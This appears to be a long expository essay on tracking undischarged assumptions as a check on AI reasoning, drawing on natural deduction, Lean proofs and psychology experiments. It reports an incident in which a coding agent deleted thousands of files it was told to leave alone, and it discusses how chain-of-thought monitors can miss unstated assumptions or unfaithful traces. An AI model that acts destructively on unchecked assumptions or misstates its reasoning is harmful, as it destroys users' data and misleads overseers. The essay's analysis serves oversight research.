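# Tracking Undischarged Assumptions as a Safety Check on Model Reasoning

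## What it means for a conclusion to rest on an open assumption

An assumption is a statement that reasoning uses without having established it. People and AI systems constantly reason from assumptions, usually with good reason. For example, to find out whether a plan would work, they suppose that it goes ahead and consider what would follow. A problem arises when a reasoner states a conclusion unconditionally even though it holds only if the assumption does.

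Suppose an AI agent, a language model that can run commands as well as write text, is freeing up space on a company's servers. It assumes that the backup is complete, infers that the company can restore every record, and tells its user that deleting the old copies is therefore safe. Each step is reasonable, but nobody has checked the backup. The conclusion still depends on what logicians would call an open assumption, one that the agent has neither removed by a logical rule nor established with evidence. If the backup job failed halfway through, deleting the old copies would permanently destroy records.

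The agent could have finished properly in any of three ways. It could report "if the backup is complete, deletion is safe" (if B then S). It could check B, say by comparing the backup with the originals record by record, and report S once the comparison comes out clean. Or it could show that S holds whether or not B does. Perhaps a second server holds the same records, in which case deleting the old copies loses nothing even if the backup is empty. (Somebody then has to check the second server, so this ending can easily swap one open assumption for another.)

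### Discharging and settling

Reporting "if B then S" discharges the assumption B, which means ending this temporary assumption by a logical rule so that the new conclusion no longer depends on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021) describes the underlying idea as making an assumption A, seeing that it leads to X, and concluding that if A were true, X would be too. "If B then S" is just as true at a company whose backup is empty. It is a conditional conclusion, meaning one that includes the assumptions it needs.

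Checking the backup settles B, which is different from discharging it. Settling an assumption means establishing it by proof or evidence, and the agent can't do that just by applying logic to its own sentences. To show that S holds either way, the agent normally argues by cases. It supposes B and derives S, then supposes that B is false and derives S again. It has then discharged both suppositions and may state S without any "if", although it still doesn't know whether the backup is complete.

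The difference matters for agents because they act on their conclusions. Discharging B makes the report honest but does not make the deletion safe. A user who reads "if B then S" still has to find out whether B is true before deleting anything, and an agent that deletes based on the conditional alone is still assuming B, even though its report does not.

Mathematics offers a long-running example of both. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where a certain function, closely tied to the prime numbers, equals zero. Mathematicians could not prove it, but they proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", and stated the condition openly. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. This settled the assumption, so the conditional theorems now hold without it, and their proofs did not have to change.

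A second distinction, between valid and sound arguments, shows why good logic alone would not have prevented the agent's error. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. It gives this example of a valid argument with false premises: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. A checker that looks only at whether each line follows from the lines before it would pass both this argument and the agent's reasoning.

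The agent opened its backup argument with one supposition but relied on at least three assumptions. The argument is valid only if the links between its steps also count as premises: if B then R, and if R then S. Either link can fail. The backup may be complete but encrypted with a key that nobody kept, or the company may be able to restore every record but still have a legal duty to keep the originals.

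### Three ways an assumption goes missing

An agent may write "suppose the backup is complete" and, several pages later, treat the backup's completeness as a fact without having checked it. A reader who has the whole text can in principle catch this without knowing anything about backups, by seeing whether the agent checked the supposition or stated its conclusion as conditional on it. This is harder when the agent writes something vaguer than "suppose", such as "the backup should be fine".

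An agent may also use an assumption without stating it. If the agent had written only "the company can restore every record, so deletion is safe", the text would not mention a backup. To notice the gap, a reader has to ask what must be true for the step to hold, which takes knowledge of the subject and judgement about what counts as a gap. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the inference from "Juan is a bachelor" to "he is not married". Some logicians would say that it leaves out the premise "all bachelors are unmarried", while others would say that the definition of "bachelor" already supplies it. Since readers can disagree about the assumptions behind even a one-line argument, they should not expect a complete and agreed list for a long one.

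An accident in September 2026 shows the harm an open assumption can do. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in under two minutes. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same incident, the developer had told the agent to copy certain files, fix and test the copies, and leave the working originals alone. The agent completed ten recovery tasks successfully, but the eleventh involved rebuilding a test copy that contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the working files. While cleaning up, the agent mistook the pointers for ordinary folders, followed them, and deleted about 55,550 files when it should have deleted only about 7,300. The cleanup was safe only if the folders inside the test copy held the test copy's own files. If the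 agent never wrote that condition down, a reader of its reasoning would have had no stated assumption to challenge.

The same accident also damaged the developer's Git repository, which stores past versions of files. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the contents needed to restore them were gone. An agent that checked the backup by looking only at such a list would have reported B as settled when B was false.

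In the remaining case, the agent states the assumption while working but omits it from the final report. For example, it writes "assuming the backup is complete, deletion is safe" in its notes, then tells the user "deletion is safe". Anyone with both texts can catch the omission by comparing them, but most users read only the message.

### Reasoning traces and monitors

A model's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, is the text it writes while working towards an answer. A monitor is a program, often itself a language model, that reads another model's reasoning or actions and flags problems. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe reading traces as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. The opportunity exists because current models reason in ordinary language. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025)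 adds, citing earlier work, that on sufficiently difficult tasks a model has to do part of its computation in the trace, so the trace reveals at least some of the reasoning that matters. The opportunity is fragile because developers could lose it, for instance by changing what they reward in training or by adopting models that reason in internal states instead of words.

Most interest in monitors has been in catching an intent to misbehave. A forgotten supposition is a more modest target, since the agent in the backup example means no harm and hides nothing, but the same limits apply. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes measuring two properties of a trace: legibility, whether a reader can follow it, and coverage, whether it contains the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same answer. An assumption that the model uses but never states is a failure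 of coverage, and reading the trace more carefully will not fix it.

A trace may not be the reasoning that produced the answer. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that the plans and reasons an agent writes down may be plausible justifications after the fact, with no causal part in what the agent does. Even so, a written argument for S that depends on the open assumption B does not establish S, whatever went on inside the model. But a monitor cannot take a trace with every assumption in order as proof that the agent relied on those assumptions and no others.

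*Verify Before You Commit* makes a second criticism that applies more directly to the backup example. Many methods for making agents reliable generate and compare several lines of reasoning, or use an outside critic, without checking whether the evidence the agent had at the time supported each step. If the backup agent runs ten times, it may assume B every time. All ten runs would then agree that deletion is safe without providing any evidence about the backup.

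Some recent work sorts claims by their support. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) describes a ledger for agent runs that marks each obligation, meaning each thing the run had to get right, as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. If "confirm that the backup is complete" were on the list, the ledger would mark it as addressed but not established for the agent that wrote "suppose B", and as unaddressed for an agent that never mentioned the backup. The middle category is useful here because a pass-or-fail check cannot separately identify a statement that the agent raised and then relied on without testing. However, someone has to list the obligation beforehand.

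### Proof assistants and autoformalization

In mathematics, software already tracks at least some assumptions exactly. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as a mathematical proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software called a proof assistant does the checking. In Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, a small trusted program called the kernel examines every step. Lean rejects any proof that silently uses a supposition outside the part of the argument where it was in force, so it blocks the plainest form of the backup mistake.

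For decades the obstacle to formalizing proofs was labour. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and has about 500,000 lines. Autoformalization is the automatic translation of informal mathematics into the language of a proof assistant, and Hales judges that it became practical in 2026. In September Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its system had produced in 11 days.

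Assumptions can be added or lost when a theorem is translated into a formal language. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example using Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes this in Lean for all natural numbers, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. But dropping the condition that the numbers be positive makes the statement false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would at least reject any attempted proof of it. An extra condition is more dangerous, because it makes a theorem weaker and easier to prove, and Lean will then correctly certify less than the author set out to show. Lean's kernel cannot check whether a translation is faithful, meaning that it adds, drops and weakens nothing.

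Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it on four criteria. Two of these are that the formal statement of the hypothesis matches what mathematicians mean by it and that the code proves that statement. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check, which included a scan of all 175,187 source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. The check found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which the system takes as true without proof.

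Rubinstein also wrote, with the help of several AI models, a 265-page guide to the proof for human readers. The 22 November version reduced the central inequality, and with it the Riemann hypothesis, to thirteen numbered hypotheses, and Rubinstein stated plainly that the guide proved none of them outright. The formal proof, which appeared within days of that version, had no open assumptions beyond the axioms. The guide is an excellent model of how to present a conditional conclusion because it lists every assumption left open.

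### What a monitor would have to do

Models that can prove the Riemann hypothesis are good at deduction, at least in mathematics, but they may still misreport what they assumed. Outside mathematics, there is usually no proof-checking kernel to enforce an accurate account. Can a monitor reliably flag conclusions that rest on an open assumption without also flagging the ordinary suppositions that good reasoning needs?

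A proof by contradiction begins by supposing something the author believes is false, and planning consists largely of supposing things. A monitor that flagged every "suppose" would therefore flag most careful work. It has to track each supposition and flag only those that the reasoning never discharges or settles.

False alarms are also a bigger problem than one might expect. In an invented example, 1 conclusion in 100 rests on a forgotten supposition, and a monitor catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 conclusions, it flags 90 bad ones and 495 good ones, so about 85% of its alarms are false. People tend to stop reading alarms that are wrong so often. A monitor that also looks for unstated assumptions needs a way to identify the ones that matter, because every argument about a server depends on trivial assumptions, such as that the server exists.

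Several lines of research bear on parts of the question, but none answers it alone. Logic sets the standard with an exact rule for which assumptions a conclusion still depends on. Experiments on people help show whether a human reader could do the monitor's job, and tests of language models help show whether the models can handle temporary assumptions when a task requires them. Studies of reasoning traces show what models write about their assumptions without being asked. Trials of checkers come closest to the monitor itself, and older work describes programs that record what each conclusion rests on and withdraw it when an assumption fails. The richest evidence comes from machine-checked mathematics, where the proof assistant records exactly part of what a proof assumes, and where researchers in 2026 have been finding what that record omits.

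## The logical theory of assuming and discharging

In the 1930s logicians worked out exact rules for making a temporary assumption, reasoning from it and then discharging it. The rules yield a simple procedure for listing which assumptions each line of an argument still depends on. A program can run this procedure without knowing anything about the argument's subject, as long as the reasoner has written out every step.

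### From axioms to suppositions

In the 1920s, logicians mostly formalized proofs in axiom systems. A proof in such a system starts from basic logical laws and derives each new line by a few fixed rules, so every line is itself a law and no line can be a supposition. Mathematicians, however, make arbitrary assumptions and see where they lead. *Gentzen and Jaśkowski Natural Deduction* (Hazen and Pelletier, 2014) reports that the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz pointed this out in seminars in 1926 and asked whether a logical theory could allow such assumptions and still prove the same theorems as the axiom systems. Stanisław Jaśkowski presented such a theory at a congress in 1927 and published it in 1934. Gerhard Gentzen, working independently in Germany, published another the same year.

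Both theories are versions of natural deduction. Gentzen explained in *Investigations into Logical Deduction* (1969), the English translation of the 1934 paper, that a natural deduction generally starts from assumptions instead of logical laws, and that a later inference makes the result independent of those assumptions. Most of these later inferences use one of three rules.

The rule of conditional introduction turns "suppose B ... so S" into B → S ("if B then S"). The new line still depends on anything else the reasoner assumed.

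Negation introduction applies when a supposition A leads to a contradiction, meaning some statement together with its denial. The reasoner may then conclude "not A", written ¬A. This conclusion does not depend on A either, and it is not a conditional.

Reasoning by cases works from any statement of the form "A or C", not only from "B or not B". Once the reasoner has derived S from each half, S depends on whatever supports "A or C" but not on either half. In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, "B or not B" needs no support, but "the backup is complete or the second server holds the same records" does, because both halves might be false.

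Hazen and Pelletier point out that when reasoning by cases reaches a conclusion S, the conclusion rests on two whole pieces of reasoning, one from each supposition. Someone who looked only at the sentences involved would think that S was inferred from two copies of S. A monitor that compares each sentence only with the few before it therefore cannot check a discharging step, because the check also depends on where the supposition began.

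### Computing what a line depends on

Logicians write Γ ⊢ A for "A follows from the assumptions in Γ". The Greek letter Γ stands for a set of statements, which is the dependency set of A. Three instructions are enough to compute it:

1. A supposition or premise depends on itself: {A} ⊢ A.
2. An ordinary step takes the union of its premises' sets, meaning everything that is in any of them. For example, Γ ⊢ A and Δ ⊢ A → C together give Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ C.
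3. A discharging step removes the supposition it discharges. For example, Γ ⊢ C gives Γ − {A} ⊢ A → C.

Reasoning by cases combines the last two, removing each supposition from its own branch and then taking the union. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Deduction Systems in Logic*, Gentzen published a version in 1936 that wrote out every assumption in full on each line. Patrick Suppes's 1957 textbook shortened this by using line numbers, and E. J. Lemmon took over the method in 1965. Here is the backup argument in Suppes–Lemmon numbering, where B means "the backup is complete", R "the company can restore every record" and S "deleting the old copies is safe":

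| Depends on | Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | B → R | premise |
| {2} | 2 | R → S | premise |
| {3} | 3 | B | supposition |
| {1, 3} | 4 | R | from 1 and 3 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 5 | S | from 2 and 4 |
| {1, 2} | 6 | B → S | from 3 to 5, discharging 3 |

The faulty report takes S from line 5 but omits that line's assumption set, which still contains the unchecked supposition on line 3. The correct report is line 6.

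Line 6 still depends on the two links in lines 1 and 2. The agent could discharge those too, which would give (B → R) → ((R → S) → (B → S)) with an empty assumption set. But this formula holds for any three statements, so it contains no information about servers. Discharging everything is not a sensible goal, because a conclusion about the world needs some assumptions that somebody has settled.

Checking the backup would not change the table. Evidence would support line 3, but S would still depend on lines 1, 2 and 3. The procedure does not track which assumptions somebody has checked, so a monitor also needs a record of those checks.

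Jaśkowski showed the same structure by drawing a box around everything that follows under a supposition. Once the box closes, no line inside it may justify a line outside. Frederic Fitch's 1952 textbook kept only the left side of each box, with a short rule beneath the supposition:

```
1 | B → R          premise
2 | R → S          premise
  |
3 |  | B           supposition
  |  |------
4 |  | R           from 1 and 3
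5 |  | S           from 2 and 4
  |
6 | B → S          from 3 to 5, discharging B
```

Writing S at the outer level on line 6 would break the rule. Boxes are easier to read than numbers but less precise. For example, if the agent noted inside the box that the disk was 90% full, the note would fall under the supposition B even though it does not depend on B. Ordinary prose has neither boxes nor numbers, and writers rarely mark where a supposition stops applying, so a monitor has to infer this from the meaning.

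### An assumption that rightly disappears

Suppose an engineer tries to restore the records and fails. The agent can now prove by contradiction that the backup is incomplete:

| Depends on | Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | B → R | premise |
| {2} | 2 | ¬R | premise: the restore failed |
| {3} | 3 | B | supposition |
| {1, 3} | 4 | R | from 1 and 3 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 5 | R and ¬R | from 2 and 4 |
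| {1, 2} | 6 | ¬B | from 3 to 5, discharging 3 |

The agent supposed B, but its conclusion, "the backup is not complete", is a good report even without an "if". A monitor that computed the sets of undischarged assumptions would pass it, but one that only looked for a matching "if" would reject it.

Line 5 shows only that lines 1, 2 and 3 cannot all be true. The agent could instead have discharged line 1, concluding from lines 2 and 3 that a complete backup does not guarantee a restore. Both proofs are valid. Hazen and Pelletier similarly point out that when two everyday beliefs lead to a conclusion someone rejects, the rules of logic do not determine which belief to give up. To decide which line to reject, the agent would have to look at the backup.

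### Checking by program

*Parallel Verification of Natural Deduction Proof Graphs* (Oswald and Rozek, 2023) describes a program that does this bookkeeping. Its input is a graph in which each node holds a statement and each link names the rule that produced it. The program computes the dependency sets itself. It puts the assumptions in layer 0 and every other statement one layer after the latest statement it uses. It then goes through the layers in order. At each node, it checks that the statement has the right form for its rule and that the sets contain the assumptions the rule requires, then computes the node's own set. Oswald and Rozek prove that this procedure correctly decides whether the proof is valid.

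General claims need one more check on the sets. To prove something about every server, a reasoner usually proves it about one arbitrary server, say server *a*. This works only if no open assumption mentions *a*. An agent breaks the rule if it supposes that server *a* has a complete backup, shows that deletion is safe there, and then, without discharging the supposition, concludes that deletion is safe on every server. Restrictions like this are easy to get wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that Irving Copi's 1954 logic textbook, which used a variant of the usual rules, went through several editions with different incorrect systems.

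### Conditionals and programs

Axiom systems have no rule for discharging assumptions, but they can prove the same conditionals. The deduction theorem states that if such a system can prove C from the assumptions Γ and A, it can prove A → C from Γ alone. Jacques Herbrand and Alfred Tarski both published the theorem in 1930, and Tarski had been using it since 1921. Natural deduction adopts it as a rule of inference that can be applied within a proof.

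The theorem's proof puts "if A then" in front of every line of the original argument and shows that each new line still follows. There are three kinds of line to deal with:

- If the line is A itself, it becomes A → A, which is a logical law.
- If the line is an axiom or a member of Γ, call it D. The axiom D → (A → D) turns it into A → D.
- If the line D came from two earlier lines, E and E → D, the rewritten proof already contains A → E and A → (E → D). The axiom (A → (E → D)) → ((A → E) → (A → D)) then gives A → D.

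In the backup argument, lines 3, 4 and 5 become "if B then B", "if B then R" and "if B then S". The agent's plain "S" was short for "if B then S", but its report mistakenly treated "S" as the whole statement. Gentzen describes the general version, which puts all of a line's assumptions in front of it, so that the resulting statement is true without conditions. A model could write this way and never omit an assumption, but its reasoning would be very tedious to read.

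An open assumption corresponds to a free variable in a program, a name that the program uses but doesn't define. Under the proofs-as-programs reading, also called the Curry–Howard correspondence, a proof of A → C is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of C. The premises B → R and R → S become functions *f* and *g*, the supposition B becomes a free variable *b*, and the proof of S is the expression *g*(*f*(*b*)). Discharging B makes *b* the input of a new function, which takes any *b* and returns *g*(*f*(*b*)), while settling B means supplying an actual value for *b*.

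The agent's faulty report is like a program that leaves *b* undefined, which many compilers would reject. Lean's kernel checks proofs in essentially this way. An axiom in Lean is a name declared without a definition, which is why Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem.

### When the list is longer than it needs to be

A dependency set can include assumptions that the conclusion does not need. Suppose the agent derives R, joins it with the assumption "the dashboard is green" to make "R, and the dashboard is green", and then extracts R again. By the second instruction, this new copy of R depends on the assumption about the dashboard. Logicians call it a detour when a reasoner builds a compound statement by an introduction rule and immediately takes it apart.

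By the normalization theorem, a series of small rewrites can remove all such detours from any proof, leaving what is called a normal proof. Dag Prawitz published a proof of the theorem in 1965. Gentzen had written a very similar one in 1933, which Jan von Plato found and published in 2008. Every statement in a normal proof is part of either the conclusion or an open assumption (in classical logic, possibly with a "not" added). A normal proof of S from B, B → R and R → S therefore cannot include any statement about the dashboard.

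Normalizing a proof can remove assumptions from its list and never adds any, but it does not always produce the shortest list. Even if an engineer has already established S by other means, the agent's proof of S from the backup still depends on B after normalization, because it contains no detour to remove. Normalizing can also make a proof longer, because it sometimes requires copying whole sections of the argument.

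A reasoner can also attach a condition that its conclusion doesn't need. Gentzen's rules allow an inference to discharge any number of copies of an assumption, "possibly zero". If the agent has proved S without using B, it may still write B → S, which logicians call vacuous discharge. The conditional is true, but a user who reads "if the backup is complete, deletion is safe" will check the backup needlessly.

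Relevant logics forbid vacuous discharge because they require a reasoner to use the supposition in deriving the conclusion. They must also restrict other rules, since otherwise an agent could form the conjunction "S and B", infer S from it, and count B as used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls natural deduction for some fragments of these logics very elegant, but says that the full systems need restrictions that many readers may find ad hoc.

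### What the procedure guarantees and what it presupposes

If the procedure derives Γ ⊢ A, then A is true in every situation where everything in Γ is true. So if an assumption B is not in Γ, a monitor can rely on this argument for A even if B turns out to be false. But B's presence in Γ doesn't show that A depends on B, because A may have another proof that doesn't use B.

The guarantee holds only if every step is explicit. Oswald and Rozek's program receives each statement with the rule and earlier statements that justify it, so it only has to compute the assumption sets. A reasoning trace gives a monitor the sentences and perhaps an occasional "therefore", so the monitor also has to work out how the sentences depend on each other. If it gets a dependency wrong, the resulting set will be wrong, and later steps will carry the error forward.

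The argument must also stay in one language, in which the same words always have the same meaning, because the procedure matches statements by their form. An agent might write "the backup is complete" on one page, "the backup job finished" on the next and "we have a good copy" on a third. A monitor that treats these as one statement may hide the assumption that a finished job leaves a complete backup. If it treats them as three, it will report gaps that any reader could fill. Identical wording can also mislead, since a backup that was complete at midnight may no longer be complete at noon.

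### Unstated premises

An agent that writes only "the company can restore every record, so deletion is safe" goes from R to S without stating the premise R → S. The procedure cannot be applied to this step, because it needs valid steps and this one is invalid as written. Philosophers call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme, and have discussed how to find the missing premise since Aristotle.

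We can always repair an invalid argument by adding a conditional premise. Here that premise is "if R then S", and for any argument from Γ to A it is "if everything in Γ is true, then A". By the deduction theorem, every other premise that makes the argument valid entails this conditional, so it is the weakest possible repair. Stronger repairs include "deleting old copies is safe whenever their owner can restore the records", "deletion is always safe" and even S itself. We cannot tell from logic alone which of these the agent assumed.

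A careless checker could therefore certify any step. For example, a monitor might prompt the agent for the premise each step needs, add that premise, and test whether the step is now valid. An agent that wrote "it is Tuesday, so deletion is safe" could supply "if it is Tuesday, deletion is safe" and pass. The new dependency set would be accurate, because it would include the absurd premise, but the check would not show whether deletion is safe.

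Gaps like this are normal. Hitchcock's *The Problem of Missing Premisses* reports on two samples of real arguments, one from scholarly books and one from calls to radio talk shows. The conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in 6% of the scholarly arguments and 7.7% of the radio ones. A monitor that flagged every logical gap would flag more than nine in ten of these arguments.

Filling the gaps would not uncover every unstated assumption either. Hitchcock cites Robert Ennis's division of implicit assumptions into three kinds. All three occur in "the backup job finished at 3 a.m., so the backup is complete". One kind supports a stated premise (the log shows the right time), another is needed for the premise to make sense (there was a backup job), and the third fills the gap between premise and conclusion (a finished job leaves a complete backup). Checking whether each step follows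 would find only the third kind, but a false log entry could be just as harmful.

### Choosing the missing premise

According to Aristotle, speakers leave out what their hearers already know. In his example, someone proves that Doreius has won a contest with a crown as its prize by saying that he won at the Olympics, and the hearer is supposed to add that the Olympics are a crowned contest. Hitchcock shows that even here the missing premise could instead be "everyone who has won at the Olympics has won a crowned contest". This could be true even if the Olympics awarded no crowns, as long as only previous winners of crowned contests could enter. Common knowledge is also a poor guide for checking an agent, because a belief everyone shares, such as that the backup runs every night, may be the one somebody should have tested.

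A more popular proposal is charity. *Enthymemes* (2010) describes it as choosing the premise that removes the argument's fault with the least adjustment, and argues that this is a mistake. Charity does badly on the deletion example because the least adjustment, read literally, is "if R then S", which would repair a terrible argument as easily as a good one. Charity also gives the arguer the benefit of the doubt, which is reasonable when trying to understand somebody. But a monitor has to find out what must be true for the deletion to be safe, whether or not the agent had it in mind. A chapter with nearly the same title as Hitchcock's, *The Problem of Missing Premises*, points out that different purposes can call for quite different reconstructions.

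Hitchcock's earlier proposal was to look for a general rule behind the argument. The method is to write "if the premises, then the conclusion", replace the repeated terms with variables, and generalize as widely as the context and plausibility allow. For the deletion argument, this gives something like "if an organization can restore every record in a collection, deleting the old copies of that collection is safe". A hospital with a legal duty to keep its original records is a counterexample to this rule. It prompts the monitor to check whether this company has a similar duty, which "if R then S" would not have prompted.

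It is hard to decide how far to generalize. Hitchcock considers the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. If the rule behind this argument covers every kind of legal status, it implies that driving should need no licence, because it is no more dangerous than cycling, which needs none. That seems unfair to the argument, so Hitchcock would restrict the rule to the legality of recreational drugs.

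Other arguments work only on a particular occasion. Ennis, on the way to Detroit airport, once reasoned that the car should turn right because a sign for Chicago pointed right. This worked on that stretch of road, but following a Chicago sign at the airport exit would have been a mistake. Software agents often pick up such rules, such as running a cleanup command that is harmless in one folder but destructive in another.

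But an agent that may restrict its rule to fit the occasion can narrow it until it covers only the present case, which makes it "if R then S" again. Hitchcock's later conditions help to prevent this. The rule must hold in hypothetical cases as well as actual ones, and it must not hold merely because its premises are never true or its conclusion always is. The premises and conclusion must also share some content, which rules out the argument from Tuesday. I expect these conditions to be more useful to a monitor than charity or common knowledge, but the monitor must still judge whether the rule is acceptable, which requires knowledge of backups and the law.

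Hitchcock now thinks it is usually a mistake to search for a missing premise, because in general none is missing. People who reason silently are not aware of leaving anything out, and they have no audience to fill it in. On this view they follow a rule of inference about the subject, as when someone goes straight from "today is Monday" to "tomorrow is Tuesday". If models reason the same way, asking one which premise it left out may only prompt it to invent one. Asking whether the same step would be safe in other cases avoids this problem, because the answer does not depend on whether the model used an unstated premise.

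### Contradictory assumptions

A complete list of assumptions is no protection if the assumptions contradict each other, because everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose the agent assumes early on that nobody has changed the records since the last backup (N), and later relies on a morning import that did change them (¬N). It can now prove that deletion is safe by supposing that it is not, citing the contradiction between N and ¬N, and rejecting the supposition. The contradiction does not depend on the supposition, so this is another vacuous discharge, and the same steps would also prove that deletion is unsafe.

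Requiring the supposition to be in the dependency set does not block the trick. Oswald and Rozek's rules have this requirement, but their worked example, a valid proof of Q from "P or Q" and ¬P, gets around it. In the case where P holds, the proof supposes ¬Q, conjoins it with ¬P, and then derives ¬P from the conjunction. This adds ¬Q to ¬P's dependency set, so when ¬P contradicts P, the proof can discharge ¬Q and conclude Q.

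The agent's report might then read "if nobody has changed the records and the import changed them, deletion is safe". This conditional is true and includes all its assumptions, but it is useless because no situation satisfies its condition. A monitor therefore has to check whether all the assumptions in a set can be true together. Checking them in pairs is not enough, because in the failed-restore example any two of B → R, ¬R and B are compatible, but all three together are not.

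A program can in principle always determine whether a set of statements is consistent if the statements are built only from "and", "or", "not" and "if". Once the statements also use "all" and "some", no program can do this in every case. If a monitor derives both S and ¬S from the same set, the set is contradictory, but failing to derive them does not show that the set is consistent.

Relevant logics stop contradictions from spreading by dropping the rule that anything follows from a contradiction. Jaśkowski also took up this problem in *A propositional calculus for inconsistent deductive systems*. In such a logic, a contradiction about the import would not prove unrelated claims about, say, the payroll. But the agent would still not know whether the import had run, and if it had, the old backup would still lack the new records.

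## Experiments on people reasoning from suppositions

A person reviewing a flagged argument has to work out which assumptions its conclusion still depends on, usually from prose without boxes or line numbers. Psychologists have tested parts of this skill with short puzzles, mostly on students with no training in logic. People can reason correctly from a supposition on such puzzles, but they find it harder than reasoning from facts and often choose methods that avoid it. They also sometimes accept a supposition just because it has not led to a contradiction.

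### Mental rules

According to one family of theories, people reason with something like natural deduction. Lance Rips proposed one version, and Martin Braine and David O'Brien proposed another. Johnson-Laird, a leading critic of these theories, gives an example of reasoning from the Chernobyl disaster in his review *Deductive Reasoning* (1999). If the test is to continue, the turbine must be rotating fast enough. The turbine is not rotating fast enough, so the test should not continue. He thinks a failure to draw this conclusion probably contributed to the disaster.

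Rule theorists assume that people have no single rule for this inference and instead argue by contradiction, as the agent did in the failed-restore example. On this account, people suppose that the test continues, infer that the turbine is rotating fast enough, and reject the supposition because it leads to a contradiction. The forward inference, from "the test is to continue" to "the turbine is rotating fast enough", takes only one step, and people do find it easier.

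A reasoner free to suppose anything could go on forever without reaching a useful conclusion. Rips's computer program PSYCOP avoids this by using its riskier rules only to work backwards from a conclusion it already has. If people reason similarly, they should make suppositions mainly when they have a particular conclusion to test.

Rips also studied memory for proofs and found that people remembered lines at the same level as the premises better than lines under a supposition. This suggests that readers treat the two kinds of line differently, but it does not show whether someone who remembers a line from under a supposition also remembers that it was conditional.

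### Mental models

Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne developed the main rival theory, in which people reason by imagining possibilities. In this theory, a mental model is a person's representation of one possibility. If a box contains either a black marble or a gray one but not both, there are two possibilities. Supposing that there is no black marble eliminates one possibility and leaves the one with the gray marble.

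In this theory, reasoners need no separate rule for discharging a supposition, but they still have to remember that they made it. They imagine the same gray marble whether they ruled out the black one because of a fact or because of a supposition.

The theory also suggests how people could forget an "if". To save memory, people represent explicitly only what is true in each possibility. On hearing "if the backup is complete, deletion is safe", they would imagine a complete backup and a safe deletion, plus a vague note that there are other possibilities. Johnson-Laird calls such notes "mental footnotes" and says that people soon forget them. Without the footnote, the conditional has the same mental model as the faulty report, "the backup is complete and deletion is safe".

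Some evidence for this confusion comes from a finding that adults judged a complicated statement of the form "if A then 2, or if B then 3" to be true in just the cases where they judged "A and 2, or B and 3" to be true. Adults can interpret simple conditionals correctly, so the finding doesn't show that every "if" is at risk of being misread. But it suggests that a report should state each important condition in its own short sentence.

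Researchers have had trouble telling the two theories apart by measuring how difficult inferences are. Braine and colleagues asked people to rate the difficulty of a large set of inferences, used the ratings to estimate how accessible each mental rule was, and found that these estimates fit the ratings satisfactorily. Johnson-Laird and colleagues then counted the mental models that each inference required. The counts correlated with the ratings just as well, and they didn't have to be estimated from the data.

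Other results favour mental models more clearly. People find the Chernobyl inference easier when they read "the turbine is not rotating fast enough" before the conditional. Unlike rule theories, the model theory predicted this, because starting with the negative fact should prompt people to imagine the cases in which the test does not continue. Rips found that an inference from "A and B" was no easier for people than a similar one from "A or B", which seemed to count against mental models because "or" requires more models. Critics replied that the task was too easy to reveal a difference, and the difference did appear when people had to draw their own conclusions.

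Braine conceded that much reasoning uses mental models. *Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) describes formal rules as the view of thirty years earlier. However, Johnson-Laird is himself a proponent of mental models, and people may well use both methods. The two theories agree that a supposition adds work, either as extra steps in a proof or as something more to remember about a possibility.

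### Supposing the "if" clause

Evans, Over and Handley (2005), in *Suppositions, extensionality, and conditionals*, criticize the mental-model account of "if". On the alternative, the suppositional conditional, a person judges "if B then S" by supposing B and then asking how likely S is. Someone who thinks a complete backup would make deletion 90% likely to be safe should therefore give the conditional a probability of about 90%, however unlikely they think a complete backup is.

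People's judgements of conditionals with false "if" clauses fit this view. In the logic of the previous section, B → S is true whenever B is false. But Elqayam (2005), in *Mental Models, Model-theoretic Semantics, and the Psychosemantic Conception of Truth*, reports that people typically call a conditional neither true nor false when its "if" clause is false. If people judge the conditional by supposing B, they have nothing to judge in a case where B is false.

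A user who discovers that the backup is incomplete may regard "if the backup is complete, deletion is safe" as irrelevant, although a logician would call it true. This is harmless, since the user will not delete anything because of that statement. The suppositional view also implies that understanding any ordinary "if" involves making and discharging a supposition. People would then do this many times a day without difficulty, and their trouble with puzzles would come from having to choose a supposition or track it over several steps.

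### Knights and knaves

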